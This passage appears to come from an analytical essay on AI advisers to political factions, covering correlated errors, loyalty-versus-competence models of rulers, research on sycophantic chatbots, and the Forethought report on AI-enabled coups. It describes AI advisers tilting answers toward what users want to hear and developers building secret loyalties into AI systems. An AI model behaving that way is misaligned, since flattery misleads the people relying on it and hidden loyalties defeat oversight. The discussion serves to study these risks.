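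Oren's point about assumptions is fair. A faction can't re-examine everything it believes before each decision, and an adviser without assumptions would have nothing to recommend. The conception was dangerous because so much depended on it, including the plan for discovering that it was false. Egyptian and Syrian deception explains why the belief survived, since it made the mistake harder to detect, but it did not make relying on the belief any safer.

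Human advisers' errors are correlated too, so the faction should compare its AI adviser with them, not with hypothetical advisers whose errors are independent. Suppose human advisers are right 52% of the time, with a correlation of 0.02 between decisions, and an AI adviser is right 55% of the time, with a correlation of 0.1. Over 1,000 decisions, a normal approximation gives the faction about a 61% chance of getting more right than wrong with the human advisers and 62% with the AI. The AI's higher correlation almost cancels out the benefit of its higher accuracy. If both correlations were 0.02, the AI would give about a 75% chance.

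### Rulers who prefer loyal advisers

Rulers sometimes choose advisers in a way that makes their errors more alike. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin have modelled this in several papers. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2023), they consider a ruler who is vulnerable in some periods and safe in others but doesn't know which. He can choose a costly strong policy or a free weak one, and he loses power if he chooses the weak one while vulnerable. He appoints a lieutenant to advise him.

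If the ruler is vulnerable, the lieutenant always receives an alarm. If the ruler is safe, a fully competent lieutenant never receives one, while a less competent one receives false alarms. A lieutenant who receives an alarm can either recommend the strong policy and keep his wage, or recommend the weak one and hope the opposition will reward him after the ruler falls. If he betrays a ruler who turns out to have been safe, the ruler punishes him.

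The table gives the reward that would make betrayal worthwhile if the ruler is vulnerable 20% of the time and the wage and the punishment are both worth 1. The numbers illustrate the model and don't come from the paper.

| Competence | False alarms when the ruler is safe | Chance that an alarm is true | Reward that makes betrayal worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0% | 100% | more than 1 |
| Half | 50% | 33% | more than 5 |
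| None | 100% | 20% | more than 9 |

A competent lieutenant knows when the ruler can fall and betrayal is safe, whereas an incompetent one stays loyal because he can't tell. A ruler who fears losing office may therefore accept bad advice in return for loyalty. In the model, repression increases this fear, because a ruler who has repressed his opponents is more likely to suffer the same treatment if they replace him. He then chooses less competent lieutenants and makes worse decisions.

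If a ruler picks all his advisers for their inability to recognise a real threat, their errors have a common cause, and consulting a second adviser will not help much. Egorov and Sonin cite several empirical studies that support the trade-off between loyalty and competence. They also mention a counterexample, Franco, who appointed capable reformers in Spain in the late 1950s after nearly twenty years in power. The model is a rough guide to any particular disaster. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a co-author of an earlier paper on the same trade-off called that paper's model a "toy model", useful for showing how something works but often impractical for precise estimates.

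An AI adviser might free a ruler from this choice, because it has no career to pursue under his successor. He could then use the most competent adviser available without fearing betrayal, which would remove one common cause of his errors. But this holds only if he can be sure whose instructions the system follows. If a developer or a foreign government could secretly change its behaviour, a more competent adviser would again be more dangerous to him.

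### Advice that the user wants to hear

An AI adviser without ambitions of its own can still distort its advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that has better information than its user about a fact that matters to the user. The AI's objective combines accuracy with how well off the user feels, so it gains by tilting its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

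Users who don't realise that the AI tilts its advice towards their views mistake its agreement for information, and their political preferences begin to distort their beliefs about facts. Users who do realise it can discount the predictable part of the tilt, but they still learn less because the advice also becomes less responsive to the facts. Suppose an honest adviser's estimate of a bill's lead in public support is typically off by 3 points. A flattering adviser starts from half the true lead, adds 4 points because the leader likes the bill, and makes the same typical error of 3 points. A leader who knows this can subtract the 4 points and double the result, but doubling also raises the typical error to 6 points.

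Egorov and Sonin find that the distortion matters most when people's preferences differ from their beliefs. A faction leader who wants an early leadership vote and already expects to win it has little to gain from reassurance. But a pleasing answer could mislead a leader who wants the vote and doubts she can win, removing the doubts that would have protected the faction. In the model, better-informed users receive more accurate and less tilted advice, but greater awareness of the tilt can make the AI's messages worse. These conclusions are theoretical and depend on the model's assumptions about the AI's objective.

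They also suggest measuring the problem by varying a user's stated preferences and beliefs independently of each other. The resulting changes in the AI's answers show how responsive it is to the facts, even when nobody can change the facts themselves. A faction could ask about the same bill several times, sometimes claiming to support it and sometimes to oppose it.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model conversations between a user and a chatbot that favours the user's claims in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. In their model, even a user who updates their beliefs perfectly on the evidence can become dangerously confident of something false after long conversations. If so, having intelligent and careful members would not be enough to protect a faction from a blind spot.

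*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment that points the other way. Some participants had no chat, some chatted with an ordinary AI, and some chatted with an AI instructed to be more flattering. The ordinary AI presented arguments that favoured each participant's initial inclination, but on average the conversation still moved people's choices away from it. Of 30 decision tasks, ten showed a statistically significant move away from the initial inclination and one showed a significant move towards it. At the threshold used, chance alone would produce about three significant results, divided roughly equally between the two directions.

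One explanation is that even a flattering adviser mentions considerations that the user had missed. The experiment's tasks also differ from a faction's long relationship with one system, in which the adviser might learn what the leader likes to hear. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to use flattering AI again, so a faction that tried several advisers might choose the most agreeable one. This evidence does not show that one AI adviser will confirm whatever the leader thinks.

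### Forethought's case about coups

Seizing power has usually required the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could weaken this check in three ways. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI that surpasses people in areas such as strategic planning, persuasion, cyber offence and weapons development.

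The claim about replacing people does not depend on AI making a long series of good decisions. Soldiers and officials act as a check because they can refuse to obey, and replacing them with machines that always obeyed would remove that check even if the machines had mediocre judgement. The claim about secret loyalties does not depend on this either, since a hidden instruction could take effect on a single occasion.

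Correlated errors matter for a group with exclusive access to strategic advice. If the advice gives the group an advantage of a few percentage points per decision, the group can rely on that advantage only if errors mostly average out. A larger advantage is less fragile. If an adviser that was right 85% of the time lost 30 points when its central assumption failed, it would still be right 55% of the time, whereas the 58% adviser would fall to 28%. Forethought is concerned with systems that surpass people by a wide margin, so its case depends much less on independent errors than the casino argument does.

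A wide margin in one field doesn't guarantee one in another, though. Engineers can test a weapon or a computer program many times and correct it before anyone uses it. A faction can't fully rehearse a plan for winning over a country, and the public's reaction might depend on a judgement that the system has always got wrong. Running many copies of the system would let a small group do more work, but the copies would all share any such error.

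Correlated errors are only a limited comfort to people who want to prevent a coup. They lower the chance of success from near certainty to perhaps 60% or 90%, and either figure would be alarming. They might deter a cautious group that understood the risk, but a group that believed its errors would average out would be overconfident, and might attempt a coup that a better-informed group would have abandoned. Failed attempts can also kill people and damage institutions.

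### A weak faction's interest in correlated errors

Correlated errors may help a weak faction, because it can succeed only if unusually many of its decisions are right. When the faction needed at least 65 right decisions out of 100, a correlation of 0.1 raised its chance of success from about 3% to 28%.

The effect is even stronger when a plan works only if every part succeeds. Five judgements that are each right 55% of the time are all right about 5% of the time if they are independent, but 55% of the time if they all follow from the same belief. A faction with many moderate options should prefer independence, but a faction whose only plan has five essential parts does better if those parts depend on one belief.

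This reverses the usual advice to spread risk, but only for the faction. Its leader may accept a high chance of ruin because, if defeated, she would lose a career that was already ending. Her supporters, and the public if she reaches office, would suffer much of the harm from a run of bad results.

### Rivals with the same model

A faction loses its edge in accuracy when its rivals consult the same model, but the rivals may also share its errors. If both sides ask how the public will react to higher prices and get the same wrong answer, neither gains an advantage. A blind spot that would ruin the faction if no one else had it may therefore do little harm when every serious competitor has it too.

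When the model fails, anyone who does not use it benefits. In the two-regime example, the assumption about voters has a 10% chance of being false. If two leading parties rely on the same adviser, there is a 10% chance that both are wrong about voters at the same time. If their advisers make independent assumptions of the same quality, the chance is 1%. A third party that is right half the time would almost certainly make more right decisions in 100 than either of two parties that are right 28% of the time. When all the established parties use one model, its failure could give an opportunity to an outsider who never had a good adviser.

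Rivals sometimes ask the same model about opposite sides of a contest. Suppose two leaders, Anna and Boris, might fight for control of a party. Anna's true chance of winning is 60%, and each would lose a tenth of the value of control by fighting, whoever wins. If the model gives both of them accurate estimates, Anna will accept any deal worth at least 50% of that value and Boris any deal worth at least 30%, so they have plenty of room to compromise.

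Now suppose the model adds 15 points for whoever is asking. Anna thinks she has a 75% chance of winning and Boris thinks he has a 55% chance. She will accept no less than 65% of the prize and he will accept no less than 45%. Those shares add up to more than the whole prize, so they fight. Neither can detect the problem from their own conversation with the model, but an honest comparison of their estimates would show that they can't both be right.
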